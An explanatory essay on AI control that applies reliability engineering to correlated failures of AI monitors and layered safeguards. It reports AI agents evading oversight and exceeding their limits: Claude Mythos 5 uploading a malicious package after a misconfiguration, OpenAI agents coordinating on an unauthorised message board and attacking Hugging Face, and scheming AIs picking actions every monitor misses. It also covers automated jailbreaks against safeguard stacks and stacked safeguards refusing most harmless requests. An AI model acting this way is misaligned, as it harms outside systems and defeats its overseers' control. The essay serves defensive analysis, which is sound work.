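Reliability engineers often describe shared causes with a *beta factor*, β, the share of a component's failures that come from causes affecting the whole group. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a page from a software company's manual, states the main simplification: when the common cause occurs, every component in the group fails. If each of *n* monitors has a miss rate of *p*, then approximately:

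chance that all *n* miss = β*p* + [(1 − β)*p*]ⁿ

Suppose several monitors each miss 1% of harmful actions and β is 10%. A common cause then makes them all miss 0.1% of harmful actions, perhaps because the log they all read leaves out one in a thousand. Each monitor also has a 0.9% chance of missing an action on its own. Two monitors both miss about 0.108% of harmful actions. A third lowers this to 0.1001%, and a fourth makes practically no difference. If the monitors failed independently, three would all miss only one harmful action in a million, about a thousandth of the true rate.

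In this model, adding more monitors of the same kind cannot bring the risk below β*p*, so a developer who already has two would do better to fix the log than to add a third.

For two similar monitors with low miss rates, β and ρ are nearly equal. In this example, a β of 10% gives a joint miss rate of 0.108%, and a ρ of 0.1 gives 0.109%.

Nuclear engineers have used such models for decades, because a plant may have several pumps for the same emergency. The IAEA's *Procedures for conducting common cause failure analysis in probabilistic safety assessment* (1992) reports that most recent studies had found shared causes to be significant contributors to the risk of core damage. It suggests a "presumably conservative" β of 0.1 for a first rough calculation. It also warns that components of different designs may still contain identical parts.

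A real cause may disable only some of the components in a group, so analysts often use a separate *alpha factor* for each number of components that fail together. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a factor of about 1.1% for two motor-driven pumps failing to start together, and about 3.5% for failures with environmental causes, such as debris or extreme temperatures.

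These estimates depend on records of real failures, which are becoming scarce. The database that Ma and colleagues use contains an average of 32.8 common-cause events a year for 1997–2001, but only 3.3 a year for 2017–2020. Ma and colleagues consider this decline, though good for the plants, one of the biggest challenges for future estimates. To estimate β for AI monitors, a developer would need a similar record of what each monitor missed and whether the others missed it too.

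### A flaw that affects every monitor and every attempt

Some shared causes are temporary, such as an overloaded server that makes every monitor skip the same action. Others last, such as a kind of harmful action that no monitor recognises. A lasting flaw correlates the monitors' failures with each other and also correlates the outcomes of separate attempts.

Two hypothetical protocols each have two monitors with an average miss rate of 1%. In the first, all misses are independent. In the second, the monitors have a 1% chance of sharing a flaw that lets every attempt through, and otherwise they catch every attempt.

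| Attempts | Chance of a success, independent misses | Chance of a success, possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1% |

The shared flaw makes the first attempt a hundred times more dangerous, but later attempts add no further risk. After about a hundred attempts, the protocol with independent misses has the higher total risk.

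That comparison lets the AI continue after every catch. If the operators instead shut it down at the first catch, the protocol with independent misses is far better at any number of attempts. Each attempt has a 99.99% chance of being caught by at least one monitor, so the AI's chance of ever succeeding is about 0.01%. With the possible shared flaw, that chance is still 1%. Correlation between attempts therefore helps the operators only if they let the AI keep trying, while correlation between monitors hurts them either way.

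### Why independently written programs fail together

Separate teams can produce correlated failures even without contact. Software engineers learned this from *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the answer that most versions give. Its advocates hoped that versions written independently would fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, show why this hope is usually wrong. Imagine all the programs that competent teams might write for a task, and let θ(*x*) be the share of them that fail on input *x*. We can call θ the difficulty of the input. If two teams work independently, the chance that both their programs fail on *x* is θ(*x*)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives:

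chance that both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The square of the average is the chance that both programs fail if their failures are independent. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. That is very unlikely for a real task, so programs from independent teams will on average fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

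Suppose each version fails 10% of the time on a difficult tenth of inputs and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1% of inputs overall, so if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. But both can fail only on the difficult tenth, where they fail together 1% of the time, so the actual rate is 0.1% of all inputs. That is ten times the rate under independence, and with three versions the actual rate is a hundred times the independent one. If one version fails, the input must be difficult, so the other version's chance of failing on it is 10% instead of 1%.

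The same reasoning applies to AI monitors if some harmful actions are harder to recognise than others. An AI that can tell which actions are hard to recognise, and attempts only those, gets past both monitors 1% of the time, a hundred times the rate expected if the monitors failed independently.

Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a more gradual example, in which a single version fails on about one input in 5,000 and no input causes more than 10% of versions to fail. For a majority vote to fail less than once in a billion inputs, five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but seventeen are needed because some inputs are harder than others.

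A majority vote can also be less reliable than a single version when an input defeats most versions. An input that defeats 60% of versions will defeat a majority of five 68% of the time, and a larger panel even more often. A panel of AI monitors that needs a majority to raise an alarm would have the same problem with actions that most of its members misjudge. If any one monitor can stop an action, adding another never makes a miss more likely, although it may add false alarms.

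### Choosing versions with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to teams that deliberately use different methods, such as different programming languages or ways of testing. An input that is hard for one method may then be easy for another. With a difficulty of θ₁ under the first method and θ₂ under the second:

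chance that both fail = (average of θ₁) × (average of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. Suppose each method has its own difficult tenth of inputs, on which its versions fail 10% of the time. The result depends on how far the two sets overlap:

| Share of the first method's difficult inputs that are also difficult for the second | Both versions fail |
|---|---|
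| All | 0.1% |
| Half | 0.05% |
| One tenth, as expected by chance | 0.01% |
| None | 0% |

In theory, different methods can therefore fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini think nobody could currently justify assuming this for a real system. They expect difficulty to be positively but imperfectly correlated across methods, so deliberate diversity would still help.

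When harm occurs only if all five versions fail, and three equally good methods are available for making them, it is better to make two versions with each of two methods and one with the third than to split them three, one and one. Littlewood and Miller found no such simple rule for majority votes. Quality also matters, because two versions made by an excellent method may fail together less often than one of them paired with a very different but much worse version. A developer choosing a second AI monitor faces the same trade-off between quality and difference, and needs to know which actions each candidate misses as well as how many.

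Negative correlation sometimes occurs. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes pairs of faults in nuclear protection programs that could never cause failures at the same time. One fault could only make an output wrongly 1, and the other could only make it wrongly 0, so at least one program always gave the correct answer. But other pairs of faults in the same programs were strongly positively correlated.

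### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1985; journal version 1986). They had students at two American universities write 27 versions of one program from the same specification. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each version had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million inputs meant to imitate a lifetime of real use.

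The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, the average program failed on about 0.07% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But on 1,255 of the million inputs, two or more programs failed.

To test for independence, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate to calculate how many such inputs to expect if the programs failed independently. The expected count was about 126, with a standard deviation of about 11. The observed count was 100.51 standard deviations higher, and anything above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

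Many of the faults behind these joint failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but they affected the same inputs. Every correlated failure involved programs from both universities, about 3,000 miles apart, so copying between classmates can't explain the result.

Voting still helped a great deal. *N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) uses the same data to compare single programs with all possible groups of three. On average, the majority of three failed about 19 times less often than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, it would have failed roughly 650 times less often. Some groups of three were less reliable than some single programs.

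Knight and Leveson concluded that the independence assumption was false for the problem they studied, and that reliability estimates based on it could be far too optimistic. They advised engineers not to rely on N-version programming in crucial systems if the safety analysis assumed independence, at least until more evidence was available. They did not conclude that the method was useless or that every other task would give the same result.

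### The dispute over the experiment

The main criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the experiment had measured a casual classroom process, with a small task, inadequate testing, and programmers who had not followed the strict development rules that the method requires. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted.

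Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. The students had also done their own testing, in addition to the 200 acceptance tests. UCLA's later experiment had also used students and a small program, and its researchers had counted identical faults instead of testing whether failures coincided. Counting identical faults can miss coincident failures, because different faults may cause programs to fail on the same input.

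Their best evidence was a NASA experiment with 20 programs and 921,000 inputs. Its results were also inconsistent with the programs failing independently. The development method was close to the one the critics favoured, and one of the critics took part.

The reply seems convincing on the main point. A better process might reduce joint failures, but the critics had no measurements showing that it would make failures independent. Knight and Leveson conceded that all the university experiments, including their own, were limited.

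The critics were probably right that stricter procedures help prevent similar faults. Bishop reports eight such faults among Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, and two among the 12 programs in a later flight-control experiment that used stricter procedures. However, a fault also has fewer chances to recur when there are fewer programs.

It is less clear whether more reliable programs gain more from voting. Removing the least reliable of the 27 programs tended to increase the advantage of a majority vote among three over a single program. But in the NASA data, the advantage ranged from about 2 to 64 times under different operating conditions and was smallest where single programs were most reliable. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini conclude that engineers can hardly tell in advance which pattern a new system will follow.

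Bishop adds that the missile task may have been close to a worst case. The program combined many conditions with OR logic, which gives a "yes" if any condition is true. If one condition is wrongly false, the mistake has no effect unless all the others are false too. Two programs that read the same inputs therefore have their mistakes exposed at the same times. If mistakes can show on only a tenth of inputs, the programs fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent, even if the underlying mistakes are independent.

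The NASA task left much less room for mistakes to stay hidden in this way, but its programs still failed together. Bishop attributes this mainly to nearly identical faults, many of which arose because different teams misunderstood the same specification. AI monitors that work from the same written instructions could also misunderstand them in the same way.

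## Whether layered AI safeguards fail together

Developers usually surround an AI with several safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Engineers call this *defence in depth*, an arrangement in which harm requires every safeguard to fail. It works well only if the safeguards fail on different occasions, and many of Knight and Leveson's 27 programs failed on the same ones. In 2026, researchers tested whether AI safeguards fail together by running several of them on the same actions.

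### Borrowing from nuclear safety

*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) starts from the US nuclear regulator's definition of defence in depth, under which layers should be independent, redundant and diverse. Layers are independent if the failure of one doesn't bring down another, and redundant if another can still prevent the accident when one fails. They are diverse if they work in different ways, which matters because a fault that stops one pump will probably stop an identical pump too.

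A near-disaster in 1961 shows why safeguards should fail independently. A B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and released two nuclear bombs, one of which began its detonation process. That bomb had four safety mechanisms. The fall disengaged one, the break-up of the aircraft disabled two more, and the fourth, a low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion. Ee and colleagues take this as a warning against relying on only a few layers. The accident also shows that the number of layers can overstate the protection they give, because a single event defeated three of the four.

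Turchin (2021), in *Catching Treacherous Turn*, applied the nuclear model to confining an AI. The proposal has four levels:

- a design that makes the AI safe, or at least makes it fail harmlessly
- limits on its abilities, with an automatic shutdown if it turns against its operators
- isolation from the outside world
- last-resort measures against an AI that has escaped

They correspond roughly to a reactor's stable design, its emergency shutdown, its containment building and the evacuation zone around the plant. Turchin points out that Chernobyl had no containment building and that some of its emergency equipment was off, so several of the usual layers were missing when the accident happened.

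If each of four layers fails 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all four fail together once in 10,000 times. Turchin also considers thirty weak measures that each fail 90% of the time. If their failures were independent, all thirty would fail together only about 4% of the time.

Both results depend heavily on the safeguards failing independently. With a beta factor of 10%, the four layers would all fail about once in a hundred times rather than once in 10,000. The result for the thirty weak measures is more doubtful, because an AI clever enough to defeat 29 of them could probably defeat the last one too. Turchin mentions Yudkowsky's similar objection that a powerful enough agent may get through every stage, and adds that the agent may also find a way around them.

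Turchin concludes that many layers of safeguards might contain an AI of roughly human ability but not a superintelligence, and that any containment eventually fails. Turchin therefore proposes using the most capable AI rarely. If each use has a one-in-10,000 chance of a disastrous error, the chance of avoiding one over 1,000 uses is about 90%.

### Four judges and a set of rules

An AI agent can delete a database with a single command, so developers often check each action before it takes effect. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested whether several such checks miss the same actions. The test used 1,119 written examples of actions an agent might take, 560 of them dangerous enough to block.

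Yang ran five safeguards on these actions. One was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one that Yang's records list as OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Two of the Anthropic judges each missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed about 1.1% of the actions, but both missed 5.2%. When one of them missed an action, the other had about a 49% chance of missing it too. Their correlation, as used in the formula for two monitors, was about 0.43.

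Pairing a judge with the rules worked much better. The rules alone missed 13.4% of dangerous actions, more than either judge, but the rules and one of these judges together missed only 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

A safeguard could also refer an action to a human reviewer. The figures so far count a referral as a catch. In the table, only a block counts:

| Safeguards | All of them miss | Expected if independent | Equivalent independent layers |
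|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 6.3% | 1.5% | 1.32 |
| Three judges | 5.7% | 0.3% | 1.46 |
| All four judges | 3.4% | 0.03% | 1.65 |
| Rules and one judge | 1.3% | 1.5% | 2.09 |
| Rules and all four judges | 0.4% | 0.004% | 2.77 |

About one dangerous action in 29 got past all four judges. If their misses had been independent, it would have been about one in 3,600. The rules caught 17 of the 19 actions that got past every judge.

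If referrals to a human don't count as catches, the rules combined with any single judge missed fewer actions than all four judges together. If referrals do count, this holds only for the judge listed as GPT-5.5. That judge referred 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate is 1.4% with referrals counted as catches and 9.8% without. A company should count referrals as catches only if it has enough reviewers to handle them, and most companies with busy agents probably don't.

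### How many layers a stack is worth

The last column of the table gives Yang's measure of how much protection a set of safeguards provides. It is the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate, if each layer had the typical miss rate of the set. Let *P* be the share of dangerous actions that every safeguard misses, and let *g* be the geometric mean of their separate miss rates. Then *gⁿ* is the joint miss rate of *n* independent layers, and setting it equal to *P* gives

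equivalent layers = ln *P* / ln *g*

For the two judges that each missed 10.5%, this is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, so the second judge added about a third of an independent layer.

The measure can mislead when the safeguards differ in quality. Two safeguards that have the same miss rate and always miss the same actions count as exactly one layer. But if one is much worse than the other, the result is above one even when the worse one misses everything the better one misses. Yang tried a crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of dangerous actions. Paired with a judge, the list scored at least 1.91. That is close to the score for independent safeguards, but complete overlap would already have given at least 1.83, so the score is little evidence that the two fail independently.

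A safeguard's accuracy when tested alone also doesn't show how much it adds to other safeguards. Yang added a pack of cloud computing rules to the rule set, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%. The new rules added nothing to any combination of three judges, because none of the newly caught actions had got past all three.

### How far the result carries

Yang detected no correlation between the rules and the judges, but did not establish that they were independent. The number of shared misses was small, and for one pair the data were compatible with anything from a moderate negative to a strong positive association.

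The rules also had an advantage on two of the three collections of actions, because their developers had tuned them on one and added rules after seeing failures on the other. The rules missed about 6% of dangerous actions in each of these two collections, but 53% in the third, which covered areas they were not written for, such as cloud security. A safeguard that misses half of all dangerous actions will let through about half of what its partner misses, even if their failures are independent.

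On another research team's collection, the rules missed 77% of the risky commands and the judges missed between 60% and 73%. Pairing a judge with the rules still worked better than pairing it with another judge, but the overlap in their misses was only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. This result is considerably weaker, and it may be closer to what developers should expect when they face actions unlike those they prepared for.

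The main limitation for AI control is that Yang tested a fixed set of actions, with no adversary trying to get past the safeguards. A scheming AI would look for actions that every safeguard misses. Two of the 560 dangerous actions got past the rules and all four judges, a miss rate of 0.4% for an AI that picks actions at random. The rate could be close to 100% for an AI that can recognise such actions in advance. Yang warns developers not to treat a score near two layers as protection against such an adversary.

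### Why another company's model may not help

Yang tried to address the correlation between judges by using a second judge from a different company, but this brought practically no improvement. Pairs that included a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Anthropic models.

Larger comparisons of language models have found similar results. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected by chance among three wrong answers. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even after controlling for company.

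The operator of two monitors needs to know how often both are wrong at once. How often they agree when both are wrong is less useful, because a monitor that only decides whether to stop an action can be wrong about a dangerous one in just one way, by letting it through. Two monitors that miss the same dangerous action therefore always agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that takes this into account. In its simplest form, it compares how often two models are both right or both wrong with how often chance would make them so:

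similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would be expected to agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, they exceed the expected agreement by 9 percentage points out of a possible 18, which gives a similarity of 0.5. Both are wrong on 5.5% of questions instead of 1%. The full version of the measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to every answer.

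Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

More accurate monitors would still help, but by less than their separate miss rates suggest. If two monitors each improve from a 10% miss rate to 1% while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the rate at which both miss the same action falls only from 1.9% to 0.5%, less than fourfold.

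All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and answering exam questions differs from judging an agent's actions. Yang's results show that newer models still share many mistakes when they act as judges, but not whether the overlap is still growing.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, suggests that changing companies helps so little because different companies train their models on much of the same public text, from which the models can inherit the same idea of what looks normal. A fixed rule or a mathematical proof doesn't depend on that training, so it can restore independence for the kinds of fault it covers. This fits Yang's finding about the rules, including their failure on actions they did not cover. Ghanem also reports that two 2026 repetitions of Knight and Leveson's experiment, with AI coding agents in place of students, found that the agents' programs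 often failed together.

Human reviewers may not be an independent layer either. Ghanem points out that a reviewer who sees the machine's verdict before forming a view may repeat the machine's mistake. Asking reviewers to decide first would avoid this, though it would take more of their time.

For AI control, the most useful part of Ghanem's proposal may be a test for whether a monitor shares the weaknesses of the AI it watches. Testers measure how often the monitor misses flaws produced by that AI, then divide this by how often it misses flaws from other sources. If a monitor misses 20% of the AI's own flaws but only 5% of the others, the ratio is four, and a developer who knew only the 5% figure would underestimate how many of the AI's flaws get through by a factor of four. The test covers only accidental flaws, though, and a scheming AI might get deliberate ones past the monitor more often.

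### What changes when an adversary adapts

When an adversary adapts to each safeguard, the question of whether two safeguards fail together splits into several. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, distinguish three quantities:

- *Shared vulnerability* is the extent to which an adversary can obtain the same harmful results past each safeguard when attacking them separately.
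- *Joint failure on one input* is how often two safeguards miss exactly the same input.
- *Failure of the assembled stack* is how often an adversary succeeds against all the safeguards working together.

None of these can substitute for another. If a burglar can open each of two locks, but only with a different tool for each, the locks have a shared vulnerability but no joint failure. Yang measured joint failure on the same input, using inputs that did not adapt.

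Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and ran an automated adversary against them with 100 harmful requests. They repeated the experiment three times. With no safeguard, the adversary succeeded 74% of the time. Five of the safeguards made no measurable difference, and a sixth reduced the success rate to 65%. The seventh, a separate guard model that classifies requests and answers, reduced it to 3%.

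Excluding the guard model, the correlations between safeguards ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, but these may not reflect shared vulnerabilities. Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran the same attack repeatedly against the model with no safeguard, and pairs of these runs had an average correlation of 0.62, which shared weaknesses in safeguards could not explain. The highest correlation between two safeguards was only 0.026 above this level, well within the variation between runs.

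The test for diversity was inconclusive. The safeguards did not fail independently, but the experiment could not show that similarities between them were the reason. About 71% of the correlation between their failures arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others.

Joint failure on one input was easy to misread. Two of the safeguards had a correlation of 1 on 800 shared inputs because neither blocked anything, so both gave the same results as no safeguard at all. The correlation was therefore not evidence of a shared weakness. A high block rate can mislead as well. On a second model, Llama-2, one safeguard blocked 64% of the inputs but hardly changed the outcomes, because most of what it blocked would have failed anyway. Running the inputs with no safeguard takes little extra work and can detect both problems.

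### Whether the parts predict the whole

Alotaibi and Ahmed then attacked the six safeguards other than the guard model as one stack. When attacked separately, all six had failed on the same 47% of requests, so they predicted that the adversary would succeed on 47% against the stack. It succeeded on 57%. The best single safeguard let through 65%, so stacking helped, but less than half as much as predicted.

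Chance variation between runs could explain much of the difference, which has been attributed to interactions between the safeguards. If two separate runs with no safeguard each succeed on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62, the formula for two monitors predicts that both succeed on only about 67%. The separate tests also predicted 67% for two of the safeguards that blocked nothing, but the assembled pair let through 75%. The prediction was too low mainly because it required the adversary to succeed by chance in two separate runs.

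Whatever the cause, a developer who tests each safeguard separately and then multiplies or intersects the results may overestimate the stack's protection. Developers can avoid this error by attacking the assembled stack directly.

Interactions between safeguards are much clearer in the treatment of harmless requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards separately, at least one led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless requests. All seven together led to 83 refusals, including 23 requests that had got through every safeguard separately. On another sample of 400 harmless requests, the full stack refused 398. Adding layers until almost nothing gets through is of little use if they also block ordinary work.

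The results also depended on the adversary. Against a second automated adversary, the guard model let through 19% of attempts instead of 3%, although this adversary made only about a thirtieth as many. The guard model had looked by far the best safeguard, but its measured performance dropped the most under the new adversary. A correlation or miss rate measured with a single kind of attack may therefore not hold for others.

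The difference between the three quantities carries over to current systems, but the percentages probably don't, because both target models were small and old by 2026 standards.

### Training techniques with the same weaknesses

A control protocol is a layer of protection behind the training meant to make an AI safe. If that training works, the monitors have little to catch. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether different training and design techniques would fail under the same conditions.

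They compare seven techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail:

- the technique costs too much for developers to use it
- AI abilities become extreme, or improve in sudden jumps
- AIs learn early in training to pretend to be aligned
- several AIs collude
- training on a narrow bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely
- checking an answer is not much easier than producing it
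- an AI draws dangerous lessons from its safety training

The inexpensive safety techniques share most of their weaknesses. They include training on human feedback, training on feedback from another AI, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. All three add a stage of training to an existing model and depend on a person or an AI being able to recognise a good answer.

Dung and Mai consider debate and representation engineering a more promising combination. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge, which may expose an AI that is pretending to be aligned. In representation engineering, researchers change how a model internally represents concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai conclude that each technique covers most of the other's weaknesses, but that both could fail if the AI draws dangerous lessons from its training.

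Two other, more ambitious techniques have fewer weaknesses but would cost much more. One would build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and the other would build up an AI's abilities by having people break work into small tasks for it. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects may be better placed to try these techniques than companies racing each other.

Their analysis is theoretical, and they call it exploratory. It relies on judgements about whether a weakness applies to a technique, not on measured failure rates, and new evidence could easily change some of those judgements. Two techniques can also share a weakness without failing on the same occasion. Still, they seem right to advise that a less reliable technique may add more safety than a more reliable one if it fails under different conditions.

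Dung and Mai leave out monitoring, which they consider importantly different from the techniques they compare. Control is designed to have some independence from training, because it assumes that the AI may be trying to cause harm. But if a developer trains the monitor with the same techniques as the AI it watches, one failure of training could produce both an AI that attacks and a monitor that lets the attack through. A developer who wants control as a separate layer should therefore not rely entirely on such monitors.

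### One wrong setting

Safeguards can fail together from causes unrelated to how well they judge an action. One such cause led to the four break-ins by Claude models during cybersecurity tests, which Anthropic reported in September 2026. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

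The tests relied on isolation. Testers can safely let a model attempt dangerous things if it cannot reach the outside world. Once the misconfiguration removed that isolation, the main protection left was the models' own restraint.

That restraint was not an independent layer. The models had been assured that nothing around them was real, and the wrong setting that opened the network also made that assurance false. So a single error removed a barrier and left the models with a false reason to ignore the danger. Anthropic found that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt at concealment.

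Even a correct description might not have stopped them, because in UK AISI's replays Mythos 5 attacked no less often when it was told that its target was real.

A faulty set-up affects every test that uses it, so separate attempts can also fail together. Four incidents with a common cause are therefore poor evidence of how often isolation fails in general, but better evidence that operators should check isolation in a way that doesn't depend on the same settings. For example, a separate device could cut the connection whenever a supposedly isolated machine reached an outside address. It would not need to judge what the AI intended, and it would still work if the AI, the testers and every monitoring model all treated the environment as a simulation.

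## How learning, repairs and growing capability change the odds

When testers correct a wrong network setting, the next AI they test faces a better safeguard. Most of the formulas so far give every attempt the same chance of success. In practice, operators repair the weaknesses they find, AIs may learn from earlier attempts, and developers keep building more capable models. The chance that an attempt succeeds can therefore fall for a while and then rise again.

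### Why later repairs help less

Engineers call the improvement that comes from finding and fixing a program's faults *reliability growth*. Littlewood and Strigini illustrate it with test data from a command and control system. At several points in the testing, a statistical model estimated how long the program would run, on average, before it failed again:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to next failure | Test time ÷ mean time |
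|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | 70 |

The mean time to failure rose less than fourfold, while total test time rose nearly twelvefold. These are estimates for a single program, but Littlewood and Strigini report consistently seeing the same diminishing returns in their own work.

The likely reason is that testing finds the large weaknesses first. Suppose a control protocol has ten weaknesses that each let through one attempt in 100, and a thousand that each let through one in 100,000. Its hazard starts at about 10%. If operators survive every failure and repair the weakness behind it, the hazard falls to about 1% after 500 attempts, because nearly all the large weaknesses have been repaired by then. After another 49,500 attempts, it falls only to about 0.6%.

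Real faults can be much smaller than that. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems where about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

In the test data, the mean time to failure grew roughly with the square root of total test time. If that pattern continued forever, the hazards would add up without limit, so repairs alone would not prevent eventual failure.

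A repair can also add a fault. Suppose it removes a weakness that lets through one attempt in 100,000, but has a 1% chance of creating one that lets through one in 100. On average, the repair adds ten times as much risk as it removes. Littlewood and Strigini note that most models of reliability growth assume perfect repairs or average out the setbacks, which they consider unacceptable for safety-critical systems. In their view, operators can become confident in a repair only by running the system for a long time without a failure caused by that repair. Operators who repair a protocol every week never build up such a record.

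Debugging also depends on failures that people notice and survive. If an AI saved its best opportunity, operators would find the small weaknesses first and the most dangerous one last, which is the reverse of the usual order.

### Agents that built on one another's work

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity evaluation, most of them meant to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents communicated on an unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. It seems the agents were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

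The agents worked together to a surprising degree. One coordinated several projects and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others risked spoiling their own results by running experiments to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents reached milestones none could have reached alone. The figures are approximate because the data was missing a little of the activity and the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

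OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes agents continuing where others had stopped. Some agents refused to take part, but others changed their minds under the group's influence. One recognised that it should not run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

Sharing of this kind can make a break-in far more likely. Suppose a break-in requires three discoveries, and each of 700 agents has a 1% chance of making each one. If the agents are isolated, a single agent has to make all three, and the chance that any of them does is about 0.07%. If they share what they find, different agents can make the three discoveries, and the chance that the group makes them all is about 99.7%.

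All agents that can exchange information are therefore better treated as one adversary, whose chance of success grows as it works. The 700 agents took part in one connected attack, so they shouldn't count as 700 successes. Their attempts shouldn't be treated as independent either, because each failure could leave something useful for the other agents. Testing agents in isolation would reveal little about what such a group could do.

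A large group of agents also produces more activity for monitors to notice. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that if its current monitoring of agents' reasoning had been running, it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

The events before the break-in show that a repair can fail within days. An agent left the first known message for other agents on 12 May, during training. Later that month, a team at OpenAI noticed such messages and unauthorised internet access, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not understand their significance. The security team closed one route, removed exposed passwords and keys, and rebuilt the affected service, which also wiped the messages. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave each other messages.

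Wiping the board erased what the agents had written there, but the model kept what it had learned in training. OpenAI found that unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model behind most of the attack. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common, and training then reinforced them. Training can therefore strengthen the behaviour a developer is trying to contain.

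Some repairs may achieve much more. In a test built after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. OpenAI has also shortened its response time. For the most severe alerts, it now expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

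### Safer systems or safer survivors

A falling failure rate may look like the result of learning and repair even when no deployment has become safer. Suppose half of a company's deployments have a 10% chance of failing each year, the other half have a 0.1% chance, and these chances never change. About 5% of the deployments fail in the first year, but about 1.3% of the survivors fail in the twentieth. The rate falls because most of the high-risk deployments have already failed by then.

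The company faces less risk from the deployments that remain, but the risk from a new deployment of the same kind would start at 5% again. If repairs had caused the fall in risk, the new deployment could have benefited from them.

The same ambiguity appears in data on AI agents' ability to finish tasks. METR measures a task's length by how long a person needs to complete it, and agents succeed less often at longer tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord observed in 2025 that the data fitted well with a constant hazard, or chance of failure, per minute of human working time. Each agent would then have a half-life, so one that completed half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. In February 2026, Ord changed his mind and concluded that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on".

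Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the curve of success against task length can't establish that the hazard falls. If each task had a constant hazard but some tasks were harder than others, the average curve would still look as if the hazard fell. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes as a task goes on. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, two separate runs both succeed 64% of the time. With a constant hazard, a single run of a similar two-hour task also succeeds 64% of the time, because it amounts to two one-hour runs in a row. The two-hour run succeeds more often than that if the hazard falls during the task, because the second hour is then safer than the first, and less often if the hazard rises.

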